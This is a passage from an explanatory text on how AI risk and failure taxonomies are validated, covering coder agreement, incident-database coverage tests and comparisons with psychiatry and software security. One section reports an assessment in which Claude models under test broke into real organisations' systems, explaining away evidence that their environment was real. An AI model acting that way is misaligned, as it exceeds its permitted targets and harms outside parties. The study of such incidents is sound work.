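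Shi and colleagues reported a pooled kappa of 0.66, but half of their 12 failure modes scored below 0.5. They merged these six into "Others" in their main chart and printed the kappa for each remaining category beside its results. This is sensible because it stops readers from relying on distinctions that the coders couldn't make reliably.

Agreement tends to be higher for broader categories, because two coders who choose different but neighbouring patterns may still agree on the root cause. When Fei and colleagues compared an AI judge with their human experts, kappa was 0.75 for the 45 patterns and 0.83 for the four root causes that group them. They also warn that agreement was uneven, and treat the group covering depth of thought and adaptability as less certain than the others. This matters because that group is close to their main conclusion, that agents fail to check and rethink their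 own work.

### AI models as coders

AI models can label thousands of cases cheaply, and researchers increasingly use them for this, but the models often agree poorly with each other. Huang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same draft labels to correct. They calculated kappa only for failures that both models marked as central and placed at roughly the same point. Sharing a draft and excluding failures that only one model identified should both have raised agreement, but kappa still ranged from 0.641 for shopping down to 0.230 for BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks.

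The researchers attribute the lowest scores to more complex taxonomies. The number of categories can't be the whole explanation, since agreement was 0.525 on a set of science tasks with 15 failure modes but 0.297 on a set of text games with six. A human expert settled the conflicts afterwards, so the final labels may be much better than these figures suggest. *MAESTRO* (2026) also found that AI judges given the same inputs and definitions can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure.

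When Potts and Sudhof's models read the conversations themselves, their agreement (pooled kappa) was 0.52. It rose to 0.81 when they instead read only a short summary of warning signs that they and a third model had already marked. With both the summary and the conversation, it was 0.68. Potts and Sudhof chose the summary alone as "clearly superior", although this meant the models judged each conversation without having it in front of them.

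The summary could have raised agreement by removing distractions, which would make the labels more accurate, or by removing evidence. If all three models miss a false claim in a conversation, it won't appear in the summary, and both coders will agree that nothing was wrong. Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, as Kohli's experiment with nine AI judges showed. Agreement between the models can't show which explanation is right, so the researchers would need people to study a sample of the conversations closely and see which method gives more accurate labels.

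### Perfect agreement on a useless taxonomy

A taxonomy can have high agreement between coders and still give no information about the dangers of AI. For example, a taxonomy could sort AI incidents by the first letter of the responsible company's name. Coders would agree on almost every case, though they might disagree about whether an incident belongs to Google or to its parent company, Alphabet. Kappa would be close to 1. With one more category for names that start with a digit, the taxonomy would also be complete, and each case would belong in only one category. It would then have three of the properties that publishers most often claim.

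Coders can't get a high kappa by putting every case in the same category, because the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. But kappa can still reach 1 when coders sort cases by an irrelevant feature, if that feature varies from case to case and is easy to see.

Coders can also agree on a wrong label, even when the taxonomy is sensible. In Luan and colleagues' study, a fourth annotator reviewed all the evidence, set the final labels and could overrule the other three. The first three had agreed on every detail of 210 cases, including the categories and the exact step where the failure began. The reviewer changed 23 of them, or 11%. In 16 cases, all three had assigned the category for violating a task's constraints, and the reviewer removed it. Some of the reviewer's changes may have been mistakes, in which case the final labels are wrong rather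 than the unanimous ones.

### Lessons from psychiatry

Psychiatrists have argued about reliability and validity for decades, because they too have to sort complicated cases without a laboratory test. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, and neither knew what the other had concluded. This is a harder test of agreement than having both watch one interview, because a patient may describe different symptoms on different days.

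In 2013, Darrel Regier and colleagues reported how well clinicians agreed on 23 diagnoses in the DSM-5 field trials, where two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. The organisers had said beforehand that values between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable, which critics thought far too lenient. In most coding studies, the coders read identical records, so kappa doesn't reflect any disagreement that would arise from gathering the facts. An AI taxonomy with a kappa of 0.85 might do no better than these diagnoses if its coders had to investigate each incident themselves.

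A more reliable diagnosis isn't necessarily more valid, since clinicians could agree perfectly on which patients meet a checklist of symptoms that combines three unrelated illnesses. Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky argued in 2003 that psychiatrists should call a diagnosis valid only if a natural boundary separates it from other conditions, or if researchers have found an underlying abnormality that defines it. By that standard, most psychiatric diagnoses had not been shown to be valid. Kendell and Jablensky still thought many were useful, because doctors can use them to predict what is likely to happen to a patient and which treatments may help.

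Their standard for validity is stricter than a risk taxonomy needs. A company can have good reasons to separate "privacy" from "misuse" even if there is no natural boundary between them.

### Lessons from software security

In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), Matt Bishop and David Bailey applied several well-known taxonomies of software vulnerabilities to the same flaws. They found that one flaw could belong in different categories of the same taxonomy, depending on the description's level of detail and point of view.

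One of their examples was xterm, a program that opens a text window on Unix computers. It ran with an administrator's powers and could save a log to a file. Before opening the file, it checked whether the user was allowed to write to it. An attacker who swapped the file between the check and the opening could make xterm write to a file that the user had no right to change. This flaw can correctly be described either as xterm checking too early or as the operating system allowing a file name to refer to a different file between the two steps.

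The email assistant's leak is ambiguous in the same way, because the assistant follows instructions from strangers and also has access to too many records. More careful coders would still disagree. Like the rule that filed every mention of personal data under "privacy", a rule that made everyone classify the leak from one point of view would raise kappa but could lead the company to the wrong repair. Letting coders record both weaknesses would avoid this, but the categories would no longer be mutually exclusive.

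The same person may also give different answers when assessing the same thing twice. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives software flaws a severity score from 0 to 10, which companies use to decide what to fix first. In a study published in 2024, Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to assess common types of vulnerability, and found that they answered some of the system's questions inconsistently. When 59 of them later assessed the same vulnerabilities again, 68% gave different severity ratings. Most participants knew that CVSS had problems and still found it useful.

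If people answer the same question differently on different occasions, some of the disagreement between them is noise rather than a difference of opinion, and discussion won't necessarily reduce it. Few studies of AI taxonomies ask the same coder to label the same case twice, although this would take little extra work.

### When reliability is necessary

Reliability still matters because publishers often use a taxonomy to count incidents, for example to see how many involved misuse or whether bias is becoming more common. If coders apply a category inconsistently, the count can be badly wrong even when raw agreement is high.

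Suppose the company has 2,000 reports, of which 100 are really misuse, and its coder labels 95% of the reports in each group correctly. The coder finds 95 of the 100 real cases but also mislabels 95 of the other 1,900, so the company counts 190 cases of misuse, nearly double the true number. If real misuse doubles to 200 the next year, the count rises to 280, and the company reports an increase of only 47%. Two coders this accurate would agree on about 90% of the reports, but their kappa would be only about 0.45, so kappa is a better indicator of the problem here than the agreement rate.

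The effect can be large, as in "repeated or stalled progress", the category with the weakest agreement in Luan and colleagues' study. Their agreement figures imply that the first three annotators found this problem in about a fifth of the cases on average, while the reviewer's final labels put it in 288 of the 536, or 54%. A researcher who used the first annotators' labels for one year and the reviewer's for the next would report that the problem had more than doubled, even if the agents had not changed.

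An unreliable category can still give a good count if its error rates are known. In the example above, the company could subtract the 5% error rate from the observed share of 9.5% and divide by 0.9, which gives the correct 5%. But to learn the error rates, the company needs a set of reports with trustworthy labels. Kappa doesn't supply these rates, because it compares coders with each other and not with the correct labels.

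Other uses need much less reliability. A red team using the list to think of attacks on the email assistant doesn't have to agree on where each attack belongs. If one tester files the hidden instruction under "misuse" and another files it under "unreliable output", they will both still try it.

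## Tests against records of real incidents

A coverage test counts the share of recorded events that fit a taxonomy. It can expose a missing category that no expert thought of, which measuring agreement between coders can't do. This works only if the records include an event from that category and the coder doesn't force it into another one.

### How the AI Incident Database collects cases

Researchers often take their cases from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near misses involving AI. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on seven years of editing the database. People send in public reports, mostly news articles but also legal claims and company disclosures. Editors decide whether each report describes an incident, and they group reports about the same event under one number. By 2024 they had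 recorded more than 750 incidents from over 3,000 reports.

The AI Incident Database's editors often have to judge whether to record related events as one incident or several. Dutch officials, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused many families of tax fraud. The editors could have recorded this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The editors recorded three incidents, one of which, *Incident 1627* (2026), combines four separate runs of one test. Anthropic had not said when that break-in happened, so the editors used the date of the disclosure.

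Many harms never reach the database. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those. Paeth and colleagues find harms to society especially hard to record, because an effect spread across thousands of people may be invisible in any one of them. For example, the editors included a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result, even though no single viewer was clearly harmed.

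The AI Incident Database also hosts taxonomies, and in May 2025 it published rules for admitting new ones, the *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy*. The policy has seven principles: relevance to the recorded incidents, scientific credibility, practical applicability, neutrality, maintenance, open licensing and compatibility with other systems. For example, definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, and categories should not blame the parties involved. The database "strongly" prefers peer review or academic validation, but sets no minimum for coverage or for agreement between coders. Admission therefore shows that a taxonomy suits the database but does not show that it is complete.

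The policy also prefers taxonomies that have already been applied to all the relevant incidents, but according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), none of the main incident taxonomies has been applied to the full database.

### Sorting incidents automatically

Language models can sort incidents much faster than editors can. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends two requests to a Claude model for each incident. The first has the model summarise the reports, list the harms and choose categories from the MIT taxonomies. The second has it rate the severity of each harm. The second request includes only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had misled the model.

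In spot checks, severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents, and by more for a few. Mylius gives no error rate for the choice of category. He advises readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) adds that language models can invent details and cluster their ratings in a narrow part of a scale.

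The MIT AI Risk Repository now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two independent experts. This is more reassuring the better the experts agree with each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives figures for a simpler task, deciding whether an incident matches a question about a particular kind of harm. For injuries involving self-driving vehicles, average kappa was 0.69 between the model and people and 0.56 between people. For chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. Each average came from at most six pairs, and one perfect score suggests that a rater had seen the model's labels.

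A coverage test that uses a language model also needs an option for risks that fit no category. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* used a language model to sort risks described by developers, first into the taxonomy by Weidinger's group and then into the MIT team's adaptation of it, which adds a category for failures and limitations of AI systems. Without that category, the model put many technical failures under "representation and toxicity", which held more than 62% of all risks, compared with 44% in the comparable MIT category. Every risk received a label both times, so a coverage figure would have missed the gap, and the only sign of it was the size of that one category.

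In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models sorted the incident records collected for OWASP's 2026 list into 20 candidate entries or marked them "out of scope". A biased hiring tool, for example, is a real harm but not a security weakness in a language model. The researchers count "out of scope" as a correct label for such cases, which is reasonable for a list about security. But a new kind of security weakness could also be marked "out of scope", so somebody has to read those records to find it.

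### A perfect score on 133 incidents

Huwyler (2025) reviewed 47 sources and built a taxonomy to help companies turn AI risks into estimates of financial loss. The taxonomy, published in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, has nine domains, divided into 53 more specific threats. Huwyler then used it to sort 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database had listed between 30 May and 17 November 2025, and reports that all of them fitted.

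| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| Poisoning, privacy, adversarial, biases, drift and IP threat combined | 9 | 7% |

Three of the nine domains accounted for 124 of the 133 incidents. Two incidents picked at random would have about a 45% chance of sharing a label. The score depends heavily on the breadth of "misuse", which covers any use of AI for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes". A deepfake scam and an employee's unauthorized use of a chatbot both count as misuse, although a company would prevent them in very different ways.

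The paper's two accounts of the test conflict. The methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. The results section gives it as less than six months, ranks misuse first, and includes an explanation for why there were so few cases of bias. Huwyler does not report how far coders agreed or say whether "none of these" was an allowed answer.

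Even so, 133 successes would be real evidence if the sampling and coding were sound. Let $u$ be the share of all incidents that fit no domain. The chance that 133 incidents drawn at random would all fit is

$$(1 - u)^{133}$$

If $u$ were 2.2%, this chance would be 5%. A larger $u$ would make a perfect score even less likely, so we can be 95% confident that $u$ is no more than about 2.2%. The statistical shortcut for zero failures in $n$ trials, $3/n$, gives 2.3% here.

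That limit depends heavily on honest coding. With domains as broad as "misuse", it is easy to imagine a coder finding a domain for nine out of every ten incidents that don't really belong in any. A perfect score would then be consistent with a true uncovered share of up to 22%.

The 133 incidents came from one database over half a year, so the limit applies at best to incidents that journalists were reporting in 2025. It doesn't cover new kinds of AI system or harms that nobody reports. It also counts every incident equally, so a taxonomy could fit 98% of incidents and still lack a category for the most damaging one.

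Huwyler nevertheless recommends the taxonomy to auditors as a "definitive" checklist for completeness. The test doesn't support that recommendation. An auditor who relied on the checklist would be assuming that future harms will resemble those already reported in the news.

### Estimating the share of unseen types

A coverage figure only shows whether past cases fit. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a way to estimate how often new types will appear, while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Good published it in 1953. If $n$ is the number of cases collected and $n_1$ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next case will be of a new type is roughly

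$$\frac{n_1}{n}$$

Suppose the company with the email assistant collects 50 incident reports and gives each a specific description, without using a fixed list:

| Type of incident | Reports |
|---|---|
| Gave a customer wrong information | 21 |
| Sent an email to the wrong person | 14 |
| Leaked customer records | 8 |
| Sent a rude reply | 4 |
| Promised a refund that the company does not offer | 1 |
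| Deleted a colleague's calendar | 1 |
| Exchanged hundreds of messages with another company's assistant | 1 |

Three types have appeared exactly once in the 50 reports, so the chance that the next report will be of a new type is about $3/50$, or 6%. This works because any of those three reports would have been of a new type if it had arrived last, while each of the other 47 shares its type with at least one other report.

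If the company filed the refund, the calendar and the long exchange under a broad category such as "unreliable output", no type would have appeared only once. The estimated chance of a surprise would fall to zero, although the assistant would be just as likely to do something new. Designers should therefore make the estimate from detailed descriptions before they merge any categories. Readers can't make it for Huwyler's test, because the paper gives counts for only three of the nine domains.

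The 6% estimate is a share of future reports, which could come from one unseen type or from fifty. It holds only if reports keep arriving from the same sort of source, and it depends on how people count them. If the employees had complained separately about three long exchanges with other assistants, that type would no longer have been rare and the estimate would have dropped to 4%. AI Incident Database editors make similar choices when they decide whether one disclosure is one incident or three.

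### Missing categories and neglected ones

A taxonomy may include a danger that the people using it still ignore. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* checks for this by comparing developers' concerns, researchers' concerns and real incidents. The developers' concerns came from model cards, the pages where they describe their models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, but only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those left the template's request for information unanswered. The researchers' concerns came from the 967 risks then in the MIT repository, and the incidents were 869 cases from the AI Incident Database.

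The table gives the share of each source in five of the seven MIT domains.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about the other two domains. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of the risks they mentioned and 27% of incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 37% of the risks they mentioned and 24% of incidents.

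Fraud is a neglected danger. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15% of the incidents, but developers rarely mentioned malicious use of any kind. The MIT taxonomy already has a subdomain for fraud, so adding a category would not help. Developers might instead need to be asked directly who could use the model to deceive people. Risks from interacting AI systems, by contrast, were missing from the first version of the taxonomy, and the team had to add a category for them.

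The figures in the table are only roughly comparable. The developers' shares count every mention, including text copied from one card to another, so one widely copied warning can count thousands of times. On malicious use, the gap between researchers and incidents is only five points, and people labelled the researchers' risks while GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labelled the incidents. When the team tested the model on the repository, 32 of its errors were risks that it had wrongly placed under malicious use. Similar errors could account for part of the five-point gap, but they can't plausibly account for the 18-point gap between developers and incidents.

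A large difference between what researchers study and what incident records show can be reasonable. Researchers wrote about socioeconomic and environmental harms more than four times as often as those harms appeared in incidents, and the catalog's researchers think this attention is justified. Journalists report less on harms that appear slowly and are harder to trace to a cause, even when those harms are just as serious.

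Coverage tests based on news are therefore least able to detect the gaps that are hardest to notice by other means. By the catalog's figures, a taxonomy with no category for overreliance or socioeconomic harm would still cover 94% of the incidents. Dropping malicious use would reduce coverage to 78%. These scores alone would give a designer little reason to restore the two missing categories.

A taxonomy can also have categories with no recorded incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose to US investors, and found 22 of the 24 MIT risk types among the incidents it matched. Nickerson's rule on empty categories would remove the other two, but the count doesn't show whether those harms are impossible, have not happened yet or have gone unreported.

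Incident records can reveal large gaps in a taxonomy built from the literature. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied responses to incidents rather than the risks themselves. They compared an MIT taxonomy of measures for reducing risk, built from 13 published frameworks, with responses described in 9,705 news articles. Lawsuits, compensation, withdrawn products and flat denials did not clearly fit any existing category, so the researchers added nine subcategories, which accounted for between 37% and 42% of all labels in each of three databases.

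Part of that gap reflects a change of scope, because a company that denies everything is not reducing a risk. News coverage also exaggerates the gap, because court cases are public and engineers' repairs usually aren't. Companies' own records would therefore contain a smaller share of court cases than the articles do. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge both points and present their list as a taxonomy of publicly visible responses.

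### A taxonomy tested on later cases

The fairest coverage test uses cases that the designers had not seen when they settled on the categories. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) include such a test in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, a study of failures in AI agents. They built their taxonomy in stages, using a different kind of evidence at each.

The researchers drafted the taxonomy from 397 descriptions of failures in research published over the previous five years. They labeled the mechanism behind each failure, merged labels that meant the same thing, and split labels that covered different causes. They then tested the draft on discussions from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults, after narrowing about 7,000 search results to 467 useful discussions. A language model that had not been given the taxonomy divided these discussions into individual failures, and people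 checked the divisions, which left 1,196 failures.

The researchers labelled each failure that matched a definition and set the rest aside. They added a new type only when several unmatched failures shared a mechanism, and then relabelled earlier cases. The final version has 65 types. It also records whether the agent or something outside it was responsible, the stage of the work at which the failure arose, and the ability involved. For example, an agent may fail to use a tool because it invented a wrong instruction or because the outside service was down. The two failures look much the same to the user, but only the first calls for a change to the agent.

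The GitHub stage was worthwhile because it turned up failures that were rare or absent in the literature. Failures of outside tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but only 2.8% of those in the literature. Badly formatted input accounted for 65 GitHub cases and none from the literature, so a taxonomy built only from papers could easily have left it out. Planning failures were more common in the literature, at 8.1%, than on GitHub, at 0.7%. Li and colleagues do not conclude that planning rarely fails in practice, since a programmer can see an error message from a broken service more easily than a bad decision inside an agent.

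But under their rule for new types, a failure that appeared only once on GitHub could not be given its own type, however unusual it was. A Good–Turing estimate relies on such cases. Some may have ended up in the general types, which the researchers use when the evidence doesn't support a more specific label. One of these general types, for failures outside the agent, held 77 GitHub cases.

After settling on the taxonomy, the researchers repeated their literature search for the period from July 2025 to September 2026. Twelve new studies qualified, and they reported 69 failures. Of these, 68 fitted existing types. The exception was "context collapse", which Li and colleagues regard as a candidate for a new type.

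If the 69 failures were a random sample, one misfit would mean, with 95% confidence, that the categories miss less than about 6.7% of all failures. The real uncertainty is larger, because the failures came from only 12 studies and those from the same study may resemble each other. The researchers also don't say how many of the other 68 they put into general types. Still, they fixed the categories beforehand and published the misfit, so this is better evidence of completeness than Huwyler's perfect score.

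Moving from papers to GitHub cases had exposed gaps in the taxonomy, but moving from older papers to newer ones exposed almost none. Academics may keep writing about similar failures, so the second result is mainly evidence of how well the taxonomy covers later papers. A batch of new GitHub cases or a company's private logs would have been a harder test.

Agreement between coders was moderate to good. Early trials gave kappas of only 0.3 to 0.4, so the researchers rewrote the rules before coding the full set. A second person, who had not seen the earlier labels, then coded 150 GitHub failures and 80 from the literature.

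| What the coders judged | Kappa, GitHub | Kappa, literature |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was responsible | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the work | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Ability involved | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type of failure | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The main annotator's agreement with a language model on the type was higher, at 0.81, on the full set of GitHub failures. Li and colleagues rightly treat that figure as secondary. They had used language models to suggest candidate labels, which may have brought the annotator's choices closer to the model's.

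### The comparison with MAST

Li and colleagues also compared their taxonomy with MAST, the list of 14 ways teams of agents fail. They reported that 63% of the GitHub failures, and 67% of those from the literature, belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. Every MAST category matched at least one of their types.

The researchers did this mapping themselves, and they had an interest in showing that their taxonomy covered more. They checked the mapping, which relied on each failure's type, by inspecting 50 randomly chosen failures individually. They judged that MAST could not describe 39 of them (78%). Under the mapping, the number was 33 for the same 50 failures, so the mapping's total, if anything, favored MAST.

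But the two methods produced the same result for only 36 of the 50 failures. Because both usually produced "no counterpart", they would have agreed on about 59% by chance, so kappa is only 0.32. The exact figure of 63% is therefore unreliable, but it is probably still true that MAST has no place for most of these failures. A check by the designers of MAST, or by someone with no stake in either list, would be stronger evidence.

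The 63% measures how far MAST falls short of a scope its designers never claimed, so it doesn't show that MAST is defective. In almost half of the GitHub cases, the cause was outside the agent, such as an unavailable service. Cemri and colleagues built MAST from records of agents working together, and it makes finer distinctions about how they coordinate. A developer whose agents keep misunderstanding each other may learn more from its 14 categories than from the 65.

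### When several categories fit but none describes the case

In a coverage test, a case counts as a success once it has a label, even if the label misses what was unusual about it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents involving Claude models that show the problem. In each, Anthropic was testing whether a model could break into a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, and the models entered real organisations' systems.

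One model repeatedly claimed that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. A third worked out that it was on the real internet and stopped. Anthropic concluded that the models had read the evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task and had been willing to risk harm to do so.

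The AI Incident Database publishes definitions for the MIT subdomains, and at least five of them fit these incidents to some degree:

| Subdomain | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Somebody's data was exposed to unauthorised access | The definition concerns weaknesses in AI systems, but here AI systems were the attackers |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | The models carried out cyberattacks | The subdomain belongs under "malicious actors", and no person meant harm |
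| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | The models acted against ethical standards and their developer's wishes | Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | The models were able to break in | Ability doesn't explain why they attacked outsiders |
| Lack of capability or robustness | The models misjudged an unfamiliar situation | They were very capable at the task itself |

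The third is probably the best choice because its definition covers AI systems that act against ethical standards, even though its title suggests an AI pursuing its own goals. A coder who read only the titles might well choose the second. The incident fits a category either way, so the taxonomy's score does not fall. The score of Huwyler's taxonomy would not fall either, since an attack on the wrong company is surely an "unintended" use of AI.

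The break-ins are also hard to classify under MIT's causal categories. Anthropic ran these tests before releasing models, which suggests "pre-deployment", a label that only 22 of the 988 classified incidents in the database have. But the database entry lists Anthropic and its testing partner as having "deployed" the system, so another coder could choose "post-deployment". Coders could also disagree about whether the break-ins were intentional, since the models were trying to get in but nobody wanted them to attack a real company.

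Automated labels do no better. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) classifies the incidents under digital security and privacy, lists businesses as the affected group, and gives the system's task as "other". These labels are defensible, but someone who saw only them could not tell the incidents from an ordinary data breach at a company that uses AI.

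Two things together set the incidents apart. A supposedly sealed test was open to the outside world, and the model explained away the signs that it was. None of the five definitions mentions either one. The closest is a reference to "situational awareness" as a dangerous ability, but these models went wrong partly because they misread their situation.

Whether the incidents reveal a missing category is open to dispute. Anthropic does not consider them a new kind of misalignment, because it had already seen milder forms of both the slanted reasoning and the recklessness. On that view, they need no new category, and a taxonomy that added one after every striking news story would soon be useless. One argument for a new category is that OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident nine days before Anthropic's first announcement, so this was not an isolated event.

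A designer can look for such cases by having coders write one sentence about what was distinctive in each incident before they see the categories. Another person then judges, from the chosen category's definition alone, whether it includes that feature. For these incidents, the sentence might be "the model treated the real internet as part of an exercise", and the answer would be no for all five subdomains. Anthropic's testing had a similar gap, since before the incidents it had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets.

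## Whether a taxonomy helps people act and predict

A coverage test shows whether past events fit a taxonomy. A company also wants to find faults before they cause harm and to know which to fix first. Two other tests check whether a taxonomy helps with this. In the first, researchers compare how many risks people find or prevent with the taxonomy and without it. In the second, they use the categories to predict something that wasn't used to build them, such as how often a harm will occur, how severe it will be, what will cause it or which remedy will work.

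### Students looking for threats with STRIDE

Software engineers have used threat taxonomies for much longer than AI developers. STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, is named after six categories of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system, looks up which categories apply to each part, and works through a checklist of threats in each category.

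Microsoft was already using STRIDE routinely, and certification courses were teaching it, before anyone published a measurement of how well it worked. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen published the first in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*. They had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a publishing system for online newspapers. In the main part, 41 students worked in ten teams, and two security experts marked their reports.

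The researchers calculated two shares for each team:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct threats reported}}{\text{all threats reported}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct threats reported}}{\text{correct threats reported} + \text{threats missed}}$$

Average precision was 0.81, so most of what the teams reported was right, but average recall was only 0.36, so they missed most of the threats. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, another 16 students analysed a version of the system with some security controls and did slightly worse, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

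Results varied greatly between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Without the best team, average recall falls to 0.29. All the teams had the same checklists, although they chose different parts of the system to analyse. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more threats.

The students rated the first two steps as easy and the last two, finding and documenting threats, as normal in difficulty. But Scandariato and colleagues thought that the students did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the threat-finding step as harder also tended to find more threats, so a designer who collected only ratings of ease would have received the most favourable ones from some of the teams that found the fewest threats.

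The study measures how thoroughly people apply STRIDE, but can't show whether STRIDE is complete. The experts counted a threat as missed only if it was in STRIDE's own checklists, and as correct only if it matched an entry there. Missing a real threat outside the checklists therefore couldn't lower a team's recall, and reporting one would have lowered its precision.

The study also doesn't show how much STRIDE helps, because no group worked without it. The closest comparison is from the third year, when teams wrote security requirements before and after the analysis. Beforehand, they assumed that the system could identify its users, and none of their requirements covered deleting information. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that time out and monitoring for suspicious logins. STRIDE may well have prompted these ideas, but the teams were also on their second attempt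 and knew the system better. Scandariato and colleagues treat the improvement as a preliminary observation.

Later experiments have mostly compared one version of the method with another. Mbaka (2022) repeated one such comparison in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* because earlier results were inconclusive and gave practitioners little evidence for choosing a technique. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) note in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that few studies have looked at how organisations apply threat modelling.

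### A fair trial for a list of AI risks

A trial of an AI taxonomy needs a comparison group that doesn't use the taxonomy and some risks that the taxonomy doesn't list. MAST's designers also had no comparison group when they used MAST to improve ChatDev.

Suppose the company with the email assistant randomly divides its reviewers into two groups. One gets the list "misuse, bias, unreliable output, privacy, other", the other gets a blank page, and both have an afternoon to look for faults. The company already knows of 30 faults, ten of which fit only under "other". These results are invented:

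| Faults found | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 20 in named categories | 12 | 8 |
| Of the 10 that fit only under "other" | 1 | 4 |
| Of all 30 | 13 | 12 |

If the company measured recall only against the named categories, as the STRIDE study did, the list would seem to raise recall from 40% to 60%. Measured against all 30 faults, recall rises only from 40% to 43%. If the faults under "other" were the most harmful, the list would have made the company less safe. The experiments with car diagrams make such a loss plausible.

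The known faults should come from people who haven't seen the list, such as outside attackers or customers who complained. A third group could use a quite different list, which would show whether the company's categories help or whether any list would make reviewers more thorough. To measure prevention, the company would also have to fix what each group found and count the faults that remained.

A simple count of threats may still favor the wrong method because it ignores their priority. In an industrial comparison of two techniques, practitioners who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who considered it last, but fewer medium- and low-priority ones.

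### How software security tests its predictions

Security teams can't repair every flaw at once, so they need to know which ones attackers will use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. CVSS scores a flaw's severity and doesn't predict whether attackers will exploit it. In Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities supplies the scenarios, EPSS the probabilities and CVSS a rough measure of the damage.

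The developers of EPSS can check its predictions against what attackers later do. FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, from the association of security teams that hosts the system, explains the procedure:

1. Go back 14 months and train the model on the next 12 months of data.
2. Have the model score vulnerabilities for the remaining two months, which it has never seen.
3. Compare the scores with the exploitation that people recorded in those two months.

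The developers can also start further back to see how quickly the predictions go stale.

The fifth version of EPSS, which Empirical Security announced for release on 15 June 2026, covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares it with the fourth version on how well each ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. A perfect model would score 1 and a random guess about 0.025. On the same data, the fourth version scored 0.514 and the fifth 0.633.

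The practical benefit is less wasted work. Empirical Security says that a policy of repairing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more can select over half of all published vulnerabilities. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, attackers will use 25 of them, and the policy selects 500. Even if those 500 include all 25, 95% of the repairs go to flaws that no attacker would have used. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* calls the share of repairs that fix exploited flaws "efficiency" (precision) and the share of exploited flaws that are repaired "coverage" (recall).

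These results come from the company that trains EPSS and sells support for it, and they depend on somebody noticing the exploitation. EPSS also can't score a flaw that nobody has published, so it too has a missing category. Still, the results are a different kind of evidence from an endorsement. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the group behind EPSS included more than 170 experts, who contributed knowledge and feedback, but the model was judged by how well it predicted later attacks.

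EPSS is a forecasting model rather than a taxonomy, but the same procedure could test one. Researchers would train a model to predict AI incidents twice, once with the taxonomy's categories among its inputs and once without. If $S$ is the model's score on later incidents, the categories contribute

$$\Delta = S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}$$

If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the categories add nothing to what the other information already predicts, however many experts approved them.

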